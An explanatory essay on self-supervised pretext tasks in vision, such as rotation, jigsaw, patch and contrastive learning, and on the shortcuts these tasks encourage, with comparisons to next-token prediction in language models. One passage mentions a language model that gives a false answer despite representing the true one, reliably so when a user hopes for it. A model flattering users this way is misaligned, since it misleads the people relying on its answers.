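# What self-supervised pretext tasks taught vision and speech networks, and what this predicts about next-token prediction

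## What is a pretext task, and is next-token prediction one?

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data by making labels out of the data itself. The training procedure hides part of an input, or alters the input, and trains the network to supply the missing part or identify the alteration. Researchers call this exercise a pretext task when they set it for the sake of what the network learns by solving it. The method is attractive mostly because it avoids the cost of labelling. *A Survey on Self-supervised Learning* (Gui, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of mammograms, which hospitals collect routinely but which a radiologist must mark up lesion by lesion before a network can learn from them through ordinary supervised training.

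Rotation prediction is a simple example of a pretext task. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis, 2018) trained a network to classify whether a photograph had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Nobody has to label the photographs by hand, because the program that rotates them also records the angle. The network outputs a probability for each of the four rotations, and its loss on a photograph is the average of −log p(correct rotation) over the four rotated copies. A network that always gives the four rotations equal probability has a loss of −log(1/4), about 1.39 in natural logarithms, and a perfect network has a loss of 0.

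The rotation angles themselves have little use, but the designers argued that a network can hardly tell that a photograph of a dog is upside down unless it can find the dog, tell its head from its legs, and match this against the way dogs usually appear in photographs. They chose quarter turns for two reasons. People tend to photograph things upright, so there is nearly always a correct angle to predict, except in pictures of round objects. A program can also make a quarter turn by flipping and transposing the grid of pixels, whereas a change of scale requires resampling, which leaves faint traces that a network could detect without recognizing the object.

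The encoder is the part of the network that turns an input into a vector of internal activations, called the representation. The last layers, called the prediction head, turn the representation into an answer. After training, researchers drop the head and use the encoder on a downstream task, a later task that uses or tests the learned features. The standard test is the linear probe, introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher freezes the encoder, runs labelled images through it, and trains a single linear layer to predict the labels from the representation. The probe can only compute weighted sums of the activations, so if it succeeds, the representation already contained the information in an accessible form. Probes on the middle layers of the rotation network classified objects in photographs correctly far more often than probes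 on an untrained network did, though the rotation network was trained without object labels.

### From word vectors to image patches

Vision researchers took the idea from work on text. Around 2013 a popular way to obtain word vectors was the skip-gram model, which assigns a vector to each word and adjusts the vectors until each word predicts its neighbours well. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with "the man loves his son". With a window of two words on either side, the vector for "loves" has to give high probability to "the", "man", "his" and "son". Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors, and the geometry is surprisingly orderly. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) reported that the vector for "Madrid", minus "Spain", plus "France", is closer to "Paris"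 than to any other word.

Two shortcuts in that work show how little the predictions mattered. Exact probabilities over a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words take a lot of computation, so the team gave the model the easier task of telling a true neighbour from a handful of randomly drawn words. Unlike the closest alternative method, theirs does not approximate the proper probabilities, and they remarked that "this property is not important for our application". With five random words per true neighbour, their method got 59% of a set of word analogies right, against 53% for the alternative. They also deleted most occurrences of very frequent words such as "the", since these reveal little about the words around them. Both shortcuts make sense for someone who wants word vectors, but neither would suit a program meant to write English.

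Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, based their method on skip-gram, whose prediction task they described as "just a 'pretext' to force the model to learn a good word embedding". Predicting a missing patch of an image is much harder than predicting a missing word, because a vocabulary is finite, while the same object can produce an enormous variety of pixels. So they turned prediction into classification by cutting two neighbouring patches from a photograph and training a network to pick the second patch's position relative to the first from eight possibilities. The network was right about 38% of the time, where chance is 12.5%. This modest score didn't discourage them, because they discarded the top layers and kept the features underneath.

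### The next-token loss

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training pushes up the probability of the token that actually comes next. For a text of T tokens the loss, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, is

loss = −(1/T) × the sum over t of log p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

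Take a text of four tokens, "the cat sat down", and some invented probabilities:

| Preceding tokens | True next token | Probability the model gave it | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start of text) | the | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| the | cat | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| the cat | sat | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the cat sat | down | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The four losses add up to 7.60, and their average is 1.90. (The first token has a context too, because developers usually put a special marker at the beginning of every document.) Because the loss is logarithmic, doubling the model's probability for a word lowers the total by 0.69, whether the word was likely or unlikely. Raising "cat" from 0.05 to 0.10 therefore lowers the total more than raising "down" from 0.50 to 0.90, which lowers it by 0.59.

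Unlike the rotation loss, the next-token prediction loss cannot fall to zero, because many different words can follow "the". Its lowest possible value is the unpredictability of the text, and the model reaches that value only when its probabilities match the true frequencies of each continuation in each context. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, likewise describes training as minimising the divergence between the predicted distribution and the true one.

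During training, the model always receives the true preceding tokens, never its own guesses. In the third row of the table, for example, it predicts what follows "the cat" even if it had just given "dog" a higher probability than "cat". Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training efficient because every token in a text is both a target and part of the input for the tokens after it, so a single pass over a document yields a prediction and a correction at every position. When the model later generates text, each token it produces, including any mistakes, becomes part of the context for the next.

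### A pretext whose answers people use

Next-token prediction qualifies as a pretext task by the criterion of where the labels come from, because the text provides every target. A typical language model also has the same two parts as the rotation network. The encoder produces a vector for the current context, and the head compares this vector with one stored vector per token and converts the scores into probabilities. Developers can replace that head with one for a different task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes general language understanding as a by-product of predicting tokens, which is how a vision researcher would describe what a network learns from predicting rotations. Wang proves, under some regularity conditions, that a model which predicts accurately must place tokens that occur in similar contexts close together, much as the skip-gram vectors do.

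Developers discard the head that predicts the four rotation probabilities, but they keep a language model's head because the system writes by drawing tokens from its probabilities. Pretraining produces a base model, to which developers then apply post-training, which covers instruction tuning, reinforcement learning and everything else that comes after pretraining. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes post-training as modifying a next-token predictor for useful tasks, so the predictor remains part of the finished product. Wang's analysis gives one reason why this helps. An accurate base model concentrates its probability on a small set of plausible tokens, so post-training that stays close to the base model only has to choose among those tokens rather than the whole vocabulary.

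So next-token prediction works like a pretext task and partly serves as one, but the trained predictor is also a product in itself. This complicates any comparison with vision. A rotation network that reaches a low loss by exploiting traces of image processing has failed, because low loss was not the goal. But if a language model lowers its loss by exploiting a stock phrase, it has also become better at predicting text, which is all that some uses require. Whether exploiting the phrase counts as cheating depends on what the developers hoped the model would learn, which they seldom stated as clearly as Gidaris and colleagues did.

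### What a network represents, what it uses and how it behaves

A shortcut is an easily learned cue that solves the training task without the features its designers wanted. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but did no better than chance when the shapes changed corners, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fitted the training data (shape, location, and the number of white pixels), and they can only be told apart with test data that break the link between cue and answer, which similar pictures do not.

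Simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest features that predict the target, partly explains why they learn location and not shape. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs. In one of their datasets, each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. Shuffling the photographs among the images left the networks' outputs essentially unchanged, which showed that they relied on the digit alone.

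However, the strength of this bias depends on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression, where a rule's total length is the number of bits needed to describe it plus the bits it wastes on each training example. Suppose a crude rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes half a bit per example, while a better rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes a tenth of a bit. The crude rule has the shorter total up to 2,250 examples, and the better rule does beyond that. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched features roughly as this calculation predicts. More data did not always help, since with enough of it the networks also learned intricate cues peculiar to the training environments. Both findings are relevant to language models, which train on trillions of tokens.

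A network that uses a shortcut has often learned the proper feature too. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network to separate waterbirds from landbirds on pictures where the background always matched the bird. On its worst group of test pictures, where the backgrounds were mismatched, the network was right 38.4% of the time. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, so it had the bird features but gave more weight to the background. It may have gained those features earlier, when it was trained on ordinary photographs, but the team found much the same in networks trained from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. Some of these networks got every mismatched image in their worst group wrong, yet a linear probe could still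 read the neglected half of the image from their representations. The exception was the most extreme case, in which a digit appeared above a car or truck and the two were perfectly correlated. Researchers call it feature suppression when a network fails to encode one predictive feature because another suffices. This does happen, but poor performance alone cannot establish it.

If a probe can decode information from a model's activations, the information is available, but the model may not use it. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, asked models that handle both images and text whether a picture contained, say, a blue sphere. Linear probes on the internal activations recovered the colours and number of the other objects almost perfectly, though these were irrelevant to the question. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have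 to intervene. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe one method, which removes the direction that the probe found and measures whether the output changes. If it does, the model was using the information. If it does not, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that the probe cannot read, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out.

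A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many contexts, such as flattering the user or admitting ignorance. We can't infer a model's dispositions from what it represents or from the cues it uses on a particular task. Fedzechkina and colleagues mention earlier findings that a language model's activations can contain the correct answer while the model gives a false one. A single lapse of this kind is not a disposition, but a model would have one if it did this reliably whenever a user seemed to hope for the false answer. We could establish that only by observing its behaviour over many varied prompts.

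A rotation network has almost no dispositions, because it only picks one of four angles. We can therefore learn a lot from vision and speech research about which features a training task produces, which information it discards and which shortcuts it encourages, but much less about dispositions. The question is how well findings from tasks whose answers nobody wanted predict what networks learn from next-token prediction, and whether the evidence from language models supports those predictions.

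## What did networks learn from patch, jigsaw and rotation tasks?

Patch prediction, jigsaw puzzles and rotation prediction all train a network to work out how a program has cut up or turned a photograph. Their designers expected this to require recognizing objects. The networks learned a lot about objects, but each task also had easier solutions, some of which relied on traces in the image too faint for most people to notice.

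### Relative patch prediction

Doersch and colleagues trained a network to tell where one patch of a photograph lay relative to another. They used patches of 96 by 96 pixels and left a 48-pixel gap between them to keep the network from matching textures and lines across a shared border. Long lines can cross a gap of that size, so they also shifted each patch by up to 7 pixels in each direction. They took both patches from the same photograph because a network asked to spot a patch from a different photograph could usually have done so from a mismatch in colour or lighting.

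The network had two copies of the same encoder, one for each patch, and only two layers near the top received information from both. The team wanted most of the processing to happen before those layers because they hoped to learn a representation of single patches that would place, for example, car wheels from different photographs close together.

When the researchers looked up the nearest neighbours of various patches, some patches matched others from the same place in the frame, regardless of what they showed. The researchers traced this to chromatic aberration, which occurs because a lens focuses different wavelengths of light differently. In some cameras, the green part of the image shrinks slightly towards the centre relative to the red and blue parts. This separates green from magenta along edges, by an amount that grows towards the borders of the picture. A network that detects the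 separation can work out where each patch was in the frame, and therefore the patches' relative position, without learning anything about objects.

To measure how much the colour fringes reveal about a patch's position, the team trained another network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. It was not very accurate overall, but on the 10% of images where it did best, its root-mean-square error was .255, compared with .371 for always guessing the centre. When the team removed colour differences along the green–magenta axis, which hardly changes how a picture looks, the error on the top 10% rose to .321. This rise is better evidence that the fringes mattered than the comparison with guessing is, because almost any predictor looks good on its best tenth of images. Image content may explain part of the remaining advantage over guessing, since sky, for instance, tends to be at the top.

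For the patch task, the team either removed the green–magenta differences in this way or randomly deleted two of the three colour channels from each patch and replaced them with faint noise. The team tested the network on Pascal VOC 2007, a collection of photographs in which a detector has to find and name 20 kinds of object. Detectors are scored out of 100 on a measure called mean average precision. A detector with random starting weights scored 39.8. Starting from the patch network's weights raised this to 45.7 with the first colour treatment and 46.3 with the second. A similar detector pretrained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs labelled by people, scored 54.2. Patch pretraining helped a larger network more, raising its score from 42.4 to 61.7, compared with 68.6 after pretraining with labels.

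The patch network estimated which way each visible surface in a room faces as well as a network trained on ImageNet labels did. The mean error was 33.2 degrees after patch pretraining, 33.3 after training on labels and 38.6 without pretraining. Doersch and colleagues suggested that training on object labels does little to make a network encode geometry, because geometry hardly matters once the network has identified the object. Their nearest-neighbour searches were consistent with this. The network trained on labels matched a car wheel with other wheels at various angles, while the patch network was better at matching the pose as well.

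It's less clear that the network solved the task by recognizing objects, as its designers had supposed. Its accuracy of about 38% rose only to 39.2% when both patches came from inside large, clearly visible objects. Cars were easier, at 45.6%, but on the whole the network was about as good at the layout of the surroundings as at the objects. (People do about as well as the network at this task, so many of the pairs are probably just ambiguous.)

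### Jigsaw puzzles

Noroozi and Favaro (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, tried to reduce this ambiguity by showing the network nine tiles at once. Two tiles may both seem to fit the same place, but only one can go there, and the other tiles often show which. Their program cropped a square from a photograph, divided it into a three-by-three grid, and took a tile from a random position within each cell. It then shuffled the tiles into one of the orders on a fixed list, and the network had to identify the order. The list held at most 1,000 of the 362,880 possible orders.

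They also built a network that processes each tile separately and combines the results only in its last layers. A network that receives all nine tiles together from its first layer tends to match textures across tiles, as people often do with jigsaws, and this requires no idea of the whole picture. They gave the network many puzzles made from the same photograph, because with only one per photograph it could have learned to assign each tile a fixed position.

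Three other cues remained: neighbouring tiles tend to have similar brightness and contrast, edges continue from one tile to the next, and colour fringes reveal a tile's position, as in the patch task. The remedies were to give every tile the same average brightness and contrast, to leave a random gap between tiles, and to shift the colour channels of each tile by up to two pixels. (Against the fringes they also cropped the photographs and turned 30% of them grey.) Noroozi and Favaro then left out one remedy at a time and measured both puzzle accuracy and the VOC detection score:

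| Remedy left out | Cue that became available | Puzzle accuracy (%) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None of the three | 88 | 52.6 |
| Shifting the colour channels | Colour fringes | 89 | 51.1 |
| Equalizing brightness and contrast | Similarity of neighbouring tiles | 90 | 43.5 |
| Gap between tiles | Continuous edges | 98 | 47.7 |

In every case the network got better at the puzzles, but its features became worse for detecting objects. The gain in puzzle accuracy did not reliably predict the size of the loss in detection. Removing the gap raised puzzle accuracy by 10 points and lowered the detection score by 4.9, while removing the equalizing of brightness and contrast raised accuracy by only 2 points and lowered the detection score by 9.1. Colour fringes, the best-known shortcut in this literature, reduced detection performance least, though the other precautions against them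 may have limited the damage.

The network did not always learn more from harder puzzles. Noroozi and Favaro concluded that "a good self-supervised task is neither simple nor ambiguous". With 1,000 tile orders that differed in eight positions on average, the network solved 71% of puzzles and the detection score was 53.2. With 1,000 orders that differed in only four positions on average, it solved 54% and the detection score fell to 50.2. If two orders differ only in the places of two similar tiles, nobody can tell them apart, so the network learns nothing from such puzzles. With only six orders, the network solved 99% of puzzles, but the detection score was 49.7.

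They also ran the experiment in reverse to test whether knowledge of objects helps with jigsaws. They took a network trained on object labels, froze its first four layers, and trained the rest on puzzles. It reached 83% accuracy, close to the 88% of a network trained entirely on puzzles. So features that suit object recognition also suit jigsaws. This doesn't prove that a network needs those features, and the table shows that it can often do without them.

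The jigsaw task also affects which information a network discards. All the tiles of one dog have the same fur, so the fur pattern does little to show where each tile belongs. Noroozi and Favaro expected their network to ignore such similarities and to represent each body part the same way across dogs with different coats. That would help the network recognize dogs, but presumably make it worse at telling apart breeds that differ mainly in their coats.

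The remedies can remove useful information along with the shortcuts. Keshav and Delattre (2020), in *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum*, trained networks on four-tile puzzles and found that cropping each tile at random, which creates gaps, helped later object classification the most. Adding greying and equalizing to the random crops lowered both puzzle accuracy and classification accuracy. They got better results by starting with nearly intact tiles and cropping more as training went on. They used only 100,000 unlabelled images of 96 by 96 pixels, and their finding about equalizing conflicts with the table above, so the best precautions probably depend on the data.

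A remedy for one shortcut can introduce another. In *Learning Visual Representations for Transfer Learning by Suppressing Texture*, Mishra, Shah and colleagues (2020) tried to make networks rely less on surface texture. They smoothed out the texture in some of the training images while keeping the edges sharp, and the features from jigsaw training transferred better to other tasks. An earlier technique, which repaints photographs in the styles of paintings, had reduced the reliance on texture in networks trained with labels. But when Mishra and colleagues used repainted photographs for jigsaw training, the results on later tasks became much worse. They suspected that the network had memorized the textures of the roughly 79,000 paintings, which would have given it new low-level cues.

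### Rotation and the watermark

Rotation prediction seemed to avoid these problems, because rotating an image by a quarter turn leaves no trace in the pixels. Gidaris and colleagues saw it as an advantage that their method needed no special processing to hide shortcuts. On VOC detection, with similar networks for all methods, rotation pretraining scored 54.4, jigsaws 53.2 and patch prediction 51.1. Pretraining with ImageNet labels scored 56.8, and starting from random weights scored 43.4.

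The rotation network's activations were strongest around eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the same places as in a network trained on object labels. This fits the designers' argument that the task requires a network to find objects and their parts. But the evidence is only suggestive, because a strong activation in one place does not show that the network's answer depends on that part of the image.

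As with jigsaws, the set of possible answers mattered. Gidaris and colleagues tested object recognition on CIFAR-10, which contains very small photographs in ten classes. Four rotations gave the best features, with 89.06% accuracy. Eight gave 88.51%, and two gave 87.46% or 85.52%, depending on which two. The team thought that two rotations provided too little information, while eight were harder to tell apart and might bring back processing artefacts, because a 45-degree turn requires resampling.

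Information about objects was less accessible in the upper layers of the rotation network than in the middle ones. In a network of five blocks, a classifier trained on the output of the second block recognized 89.76% of objects, while one trained on the output of the fifth recognized only 50.37%. Gidaris and colleagues assumed that the later blocks had become specialized in rotation. If so, the task led the earlier blocks to extract information about objects but did not require the later blocks to keep it once it was no longer needed to predict the rotation.

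Rotating the photographs left no traces, but some photographs already contained a cue to their orientation. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* that many pictures on the web have a logo or watermark. Text has an obvious right way up, so a network can find the rotation from simple features of the lettering and ignore the rest of the picture.

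### Finding shortcuts with an adversary

Until then, researchers had found shortcuts by noticing odd results and had invented a remedy for each one. Minderer and colleagues automated the search. They put a small image-editing network, which they called a lens, in front of the network that solves the pretext task. The lens receives a photograph and produces a slightly altered version, and the main network has to solve the task on the altered version. The two networks train together with opposite aims. The main network minimizes the pretext loss, and the lens minimizes

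lens loss = −(pretext loss) + λ × (sum of squared changes to the pixels)

The minus sign trains the lens to make the task harder. The other term penalizes changes to the picture, since otherwise the lens could turn the whole picture grey. With a large λ, the lens can make only small edits, so it has to make the ones that harm task performance most. The method assumes that the cues a network exploits most easily are also the easiest for an adversary to hide.

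They first tested the method on shortcuts they had added themselves. They put a small arrow on every CIFAR-10 picture before rotating it, so the arrow's direction revealed the rotation. A linear probe on the rotation network's representation recognized 81.8% of objects without the arrows and 17.8% with them, where guessing would give 10%. Slightly shifting the colour channels, to imitate the colour fringes from a camera lens, reduced accuracy to 19.3%. When they trained the network with the adversarial lens, accuracy recovered to 76.8% for the arrows and 73.5% for the colour shift, and the edited pictures showed that the adversarial lens had learned to erase the added cues.

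The arrow is a clear case of feature suppression. The simple cue predicted the answer perfectly, as it did in the one exception that Kirichenko and colleagues found. The probe read only one layer, so earlier layers may have held more of the information, but it was largely missing from the layer that a user of the representation would read.

The effect was much smaller on ordinary photographs. The team trained networks on ImageNet without its labels, using four pretext tasks, and then measured how well a linear probe could recognize the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The tasks were patches, jigsaws, rotations and the exemplar task, in which a network learns to give altered copies of one photograph representations that are similar to each other and different from those of other photographs.

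| Pretext task | What the lens mostly changed | Probe accuracy without the lens (%) | With the lens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Heads and feet of animals, text and watermarks | 46.6 | 48.6 |
| Exemplar | Colour of the whole picture | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Relative patch | Colour fringes along sharp edges | 40.2 | 42.1 |
| Jigsaw | Colours towards the borders, and edges between light and dark | 37.2 | 40.9 |

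The networks without the lens already used the usual hand-made precautions, so the lens found shortcuts that those had missed. The gains of 2 to 4 points are much smaller than the 59 points it recovered in the arrow experiment, probably because an arrow appeared in every picture, whereas a watermark appears only in some, and the network still has to learn about objects for the rest. Networks trained with labels reach about 75% on ImageNet, so the shortcuts this method could find explain only a small part of the gap between them and the self-supervised networks. However, the method can't find every shortcut, because some would take large changes to hide. In the patch task, for example, standardizing the colours by hand remained important even with the lens.

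The relative-patch and jigsaw tasks were vulnerable in similar pictures, but the pictures that the lens altered heavily for rotation tended to be ones it altered little for the exemplar task. Minderer and colleagues inferred that rotation and exemplar training might complement each other. The colour precautions hid the fringes in the patch task, but in the jigsaw task they mainly stopped the network from matching colours across tiles.

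The data mattered as well as the task. When the team trained rotation networks on a million frames from YouTube videos, the features were worse than those from ImageNet, and the lens made up about half of the difference on ImageNet classification. The team then compared the lens trained on ImageNet with the one trained on YouTube, looking for pictures that one altered much more than the other. The top pictures for the ImageNet lens all contained dogs, which are unusually common in ImageNet. Those for the YouTube lens mostly contained sharp horizontal or vertical edges, perhaps because many videos have black bars around the image. The YouTube lens was also more sensitive to text, such as film credits. Whatever is common in a collection seems to become easy to learn, and can then serve as a shortcut.

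### Is a dog's eye a shortcut?

With a large λ, the rotation lens altered the eyes and noses in pictures of dogs, and it altered the legs only when the team lowered λ. Minderer and colleagues counted the eyes as a shortcut, which they defined as any easily learned feature that predicts the pretext label and lets the network stop learning once it has found that feature. The usual definition also requires that the designers did not want the feature, but Gidaris and colleagues had been pleased that their network picked out eyes.

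Minderer and colleagues did not consider what the designers wanted, because people who train a general-purpose representation rarely know what others will use it for. A watermark is a nuisance to someone who wants to classify animals, but a program that detects watermarks needs it. For any cue, one can think of a downstream task that depends on it. Developers of language models can't list every use in advance either.

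For this reason the team usually trained the main network on both the original and the edited pictures, and for the final test they joined the two representations of each picture. This raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 to 3.0 points over using the edited pictures alone. But most of that gain came from the larger size of the representation, since duplicating an ordinary network's representation also raised accuracy, by 0.7 to 2.7 points. So the cues that the lens removed were of little use for naming the objects in ImageNet, though they might have been more useful in a different test.

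### Does a better score mean better features?

The jigsaw experiments showed that a network can get better at its pretext task while its features get worse. But Gidaris and colleagues found that object recognition improved along with rotation accuracy as the rotation network trained. Whether the pretext score is a good guide to feature quality depends on what else changes.

*Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer, 2019) compared six network architectures on the same four tasks that Minderer and colleagues later used. Within one architecture, versions with higher pretext accuracy tended to have better features. Across architectures, higher pretext accuracy did not reliably go with better features. The widest version of VGG19 was the best at predicting rotations, yet a linear probe on its final representation recognized only 22.7% of ImageNet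 objects, against 53.7% for the best architecture. When trained with labels, VGG19 does about as well as the others. A more powerful probe with a hidden layer did only slightly better than the linear one, so the low score was not just due to the information being in a form that a linear probe could not use.

Part of the explanation lies in how each architecture passes information upward. In VGG19, as in the networks that Gidaris and colleagues used, the middle layers were better for recognizing objects than the last ones. The other architectures have skip connections, which add the input of each group of layers to its output, and in these the representation kept improving right up to the end. Kolesnikov and colleagues suggested that skip connections preserve information even when the pretext task has no use for it. As a test, they tried a design that guarantees this more strictly, and it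 improved the features from rotation by more than 5 points but did not help with the other tasks. So what a network discards depends on its architecture as well as its task. (Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also have skip connections.)

The best task even depended on the architecture, with rotation ahead for some networks and relative patches for others. The 2015 patch task had scored 36.2% on ImageNet in earlier work, but with a suitable modern network it reached 51.4%, better than any self-supervised result published at the time. Much of the apparent progress in inventing pretext tasks may therefore have come from the networks.

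More data also helped, though slowly. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) trained networks on up to 100 million photographs, using the jigsaw task and, separately, colorization, which predicts the colours of a grey picture. Each tenfold increase in the number of photographs improved performance on later tasks by roughly the same amount. This gain was small for a small network and greater for a larger one. Harder puzzles also helped the larger network more. Raising the number of possible orders from 100 to 10,000 improved its score for classifying VOC photographs by about 5 points, compared with 1.9 for the small network.

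Even after training on 100 million photographs, the jigsaw network showed the same pattern that Doersch and colleagues had seen in patch prediction. Its estimate of surface direction was within 11.25 degrees of the truth for 44.6% of pixels, compared with 36.1% for a network trained on ImageNet labels. But it scored only 71.0 at classifying VOC photographs, against 88.0 for the network trained on labels. The classification test favours that network, because its training also involved naming objects. Goyal and colleagues still concluded that the pretext tasks were too easy to make full use of so much data and did not seem to teach high-level concepts well.

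*A critical analysis of self-supervision* (2019) reported that self-supervised training on many altered versions of a single image taught a network's first few layers about as well as training on millions of labelled images. These layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which almost any photograph contains. Good early layers are therefore weak evidence that a pretext task is good, and tasks differ mainly in what they teach the higher layers.

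Researchers have since moved on from these tasks. By 2020, Minderer and colleagues were describing a shift towards contrastive learning, which trains a network to give related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs different ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Pretrained Foundation Models* (2023) placed jigsaws and similar puzzles in the "early stage" of unsupervised learning.

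## What do contrastive objectives keep and suppress?

In vision, contrastive learning usually starts with two altered copies of a photograph, called views, and the network has to pick out a view's partner from among many views of other photographs. The exemplar task was an early version of this. Mikolov and colleagues used the same principle to learn word vectors, training a model to tell a word's true neighbours from random words.

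Contrastive objectives gave much better results than jigsaws or rotations. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, the best-known contrastive method. A linear probe on the representation of a large SimCLR encoder classified 76.5% of ImageNet images correctly, as many as a standard network trained with labels. But contrastive learning also gives some of the clearest examples of feature suppression, because the loss only rewards the network for telling photographs apart, and one good cue may be enough for that.

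### The InfoNCE loss

Most contrastive methods use some form of a loss called InfoNCE. For a view x, its partner x⁺ and a set of views of other photographs x₁⁻, x₂⁻ and so on (the negatives), the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + the sum over i of exp(s(x, xᵢ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two representations, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the true partner. So the loss has the same form as the next-token loss, except that the candidates are the other views in the batch instead of the words in a vocabulary.

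The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose the partner has a similarity of 1 and each of 4,095 negatives has a similarity of 0. At a temperature of 1, the partner gets a probability of 0.0007 and the loss is 7.32, even though the network has clearly separated the partner from the negatives. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. A low temperature also concentrates the loss on the negatives most similar to x. A negative with a similarity of 0.5 counts 148 times as much as one with a similarity of 0 at a temperature of 0.1, but only 1.6 times as much at a temperature of 1.

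The loss rewards alignment and uniformity. Alignment means giving both views of a photograph the same representation. A network could achieve this by giving every photograph the same vector, but the negatives prevent that by rewarding uniformity, which means spreading the photographs' representations evenly over the available space. Neither property requires the network to represent any particular feature.

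### Twelve bits

Picking one view out of 4,096 takes 12 bits of information, since 2 to the power of 12 is 4,096. Suppose a program stamped a random 20-bit number on each photograph before making the two views, and the alterations left the number intact. There are about a million such numbers, so the chance that any of the 4,095 other views carries the same one is about 0.4%. A network that used only the number would find the partner nearly every time. An 8-bit number would narrow the 4,096 candidates to about 16, and the network would need another 4 bits from the picture.

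*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 pictures that each had a different watermark in the top left corner. The loss quickly dropped to zero once the network had learned to use the watermark, which left little training signal for learning about dogs or horses. A larger batch would not have helped much, because doubling the number of candidates adds only one bit to the information needed to pick the right one.

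### Colour histograms

The colours in natural photographs provide a similar cue. SimCLR takes two random crops of each photograph, resizes them, distorts their colours and sometimes blurs them. An encoder turns each resulting view into a representation, and a small network called a projection head turns the representation into the vector used in the loss. A batch of 4,096 photographs yields 8,192 views, so each view has one partner from the same photograph and 8,190 negatives. After training, developers discard the projection head.

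When Chen, Kornblith and colleagues tried the alterations one at a time, none produced good features, even though the network could find the partners almost perfectly. They suspected that the network was matching colours. Two crops of one photograph may show different things, such as a dog's head and a patch of lawn, but they usually have a similar mix of light and dark pixels in each colour channel. A histogram of these values is often enough to tell one photograph from another. Minderer and colleagues' earlier results with a lens trained on the exemplar task suggested the same cue, since the lens mostly changed the colour of the whole picture.

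SimCLR's colour distortion randomly changes the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue of each view and turns some views grey. Raising its strength from one eighth to the full setting increased probe accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%, and adding blur increased it further to 64.5%. The same increase in distortion lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. The supervised network had less to gain from losing colour histograms as a cue, because matching them doesn't help much with naming objects.

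Even one eighth of the distortion disrupts a histogram somewhat, so this comparison understates the effect. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) retrained SimCLR for longer, with the colour changes removed entirely. They did the same with their own method, BYOL, which has no negatives. Its network takes one view and predicts the representation that a slowly updated copy of itself produces from the other.

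| Alterations used in training | SimCLR, probe accuracy (%) | BYOL, probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 67.9 | 72.5 |
| All except colour changes | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Crops only | 40.3 | 59.4 |

SimCLR lost 22 points without the colour changes, while BYOL lost 9. Grill and colleagues suggested that SimCLR's objective doesn't reward a network for keeping anything beyond the colour histogram once the histogram identifies the photograph, whereas a BYOL network can still improve its predictions by keeping whatever else its copy encodes. This may be right, but the methods differ in other ways too, and BYOL also did clearly worse without the colour changes.

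SimCLR had to block another shortcut, which was unrelated to the content of the photographs. Each batch was divided among many chips, and each chip normalized the activations using the mean and variance of its own share. Both views of a photograph were on the same chip, so these statistics gave the network a hint about which views belonged together. SimCLR removed the hint by computing the mean and variance over all the chips.

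Minderer and colleagues also tried their adversarial lens on SimCLR, hoping to find shortcuts that its designers had missed. The lens mostly reduced colour saturation and blurred fine detail, two alterations that SimCLR already used. ImageNet accuracy stayed below the ordinary network's 68.9% at every strength they tried. When they removed SimCLR's blurring and colour changes, the lens helped, but the result was no better than the original recipe's.

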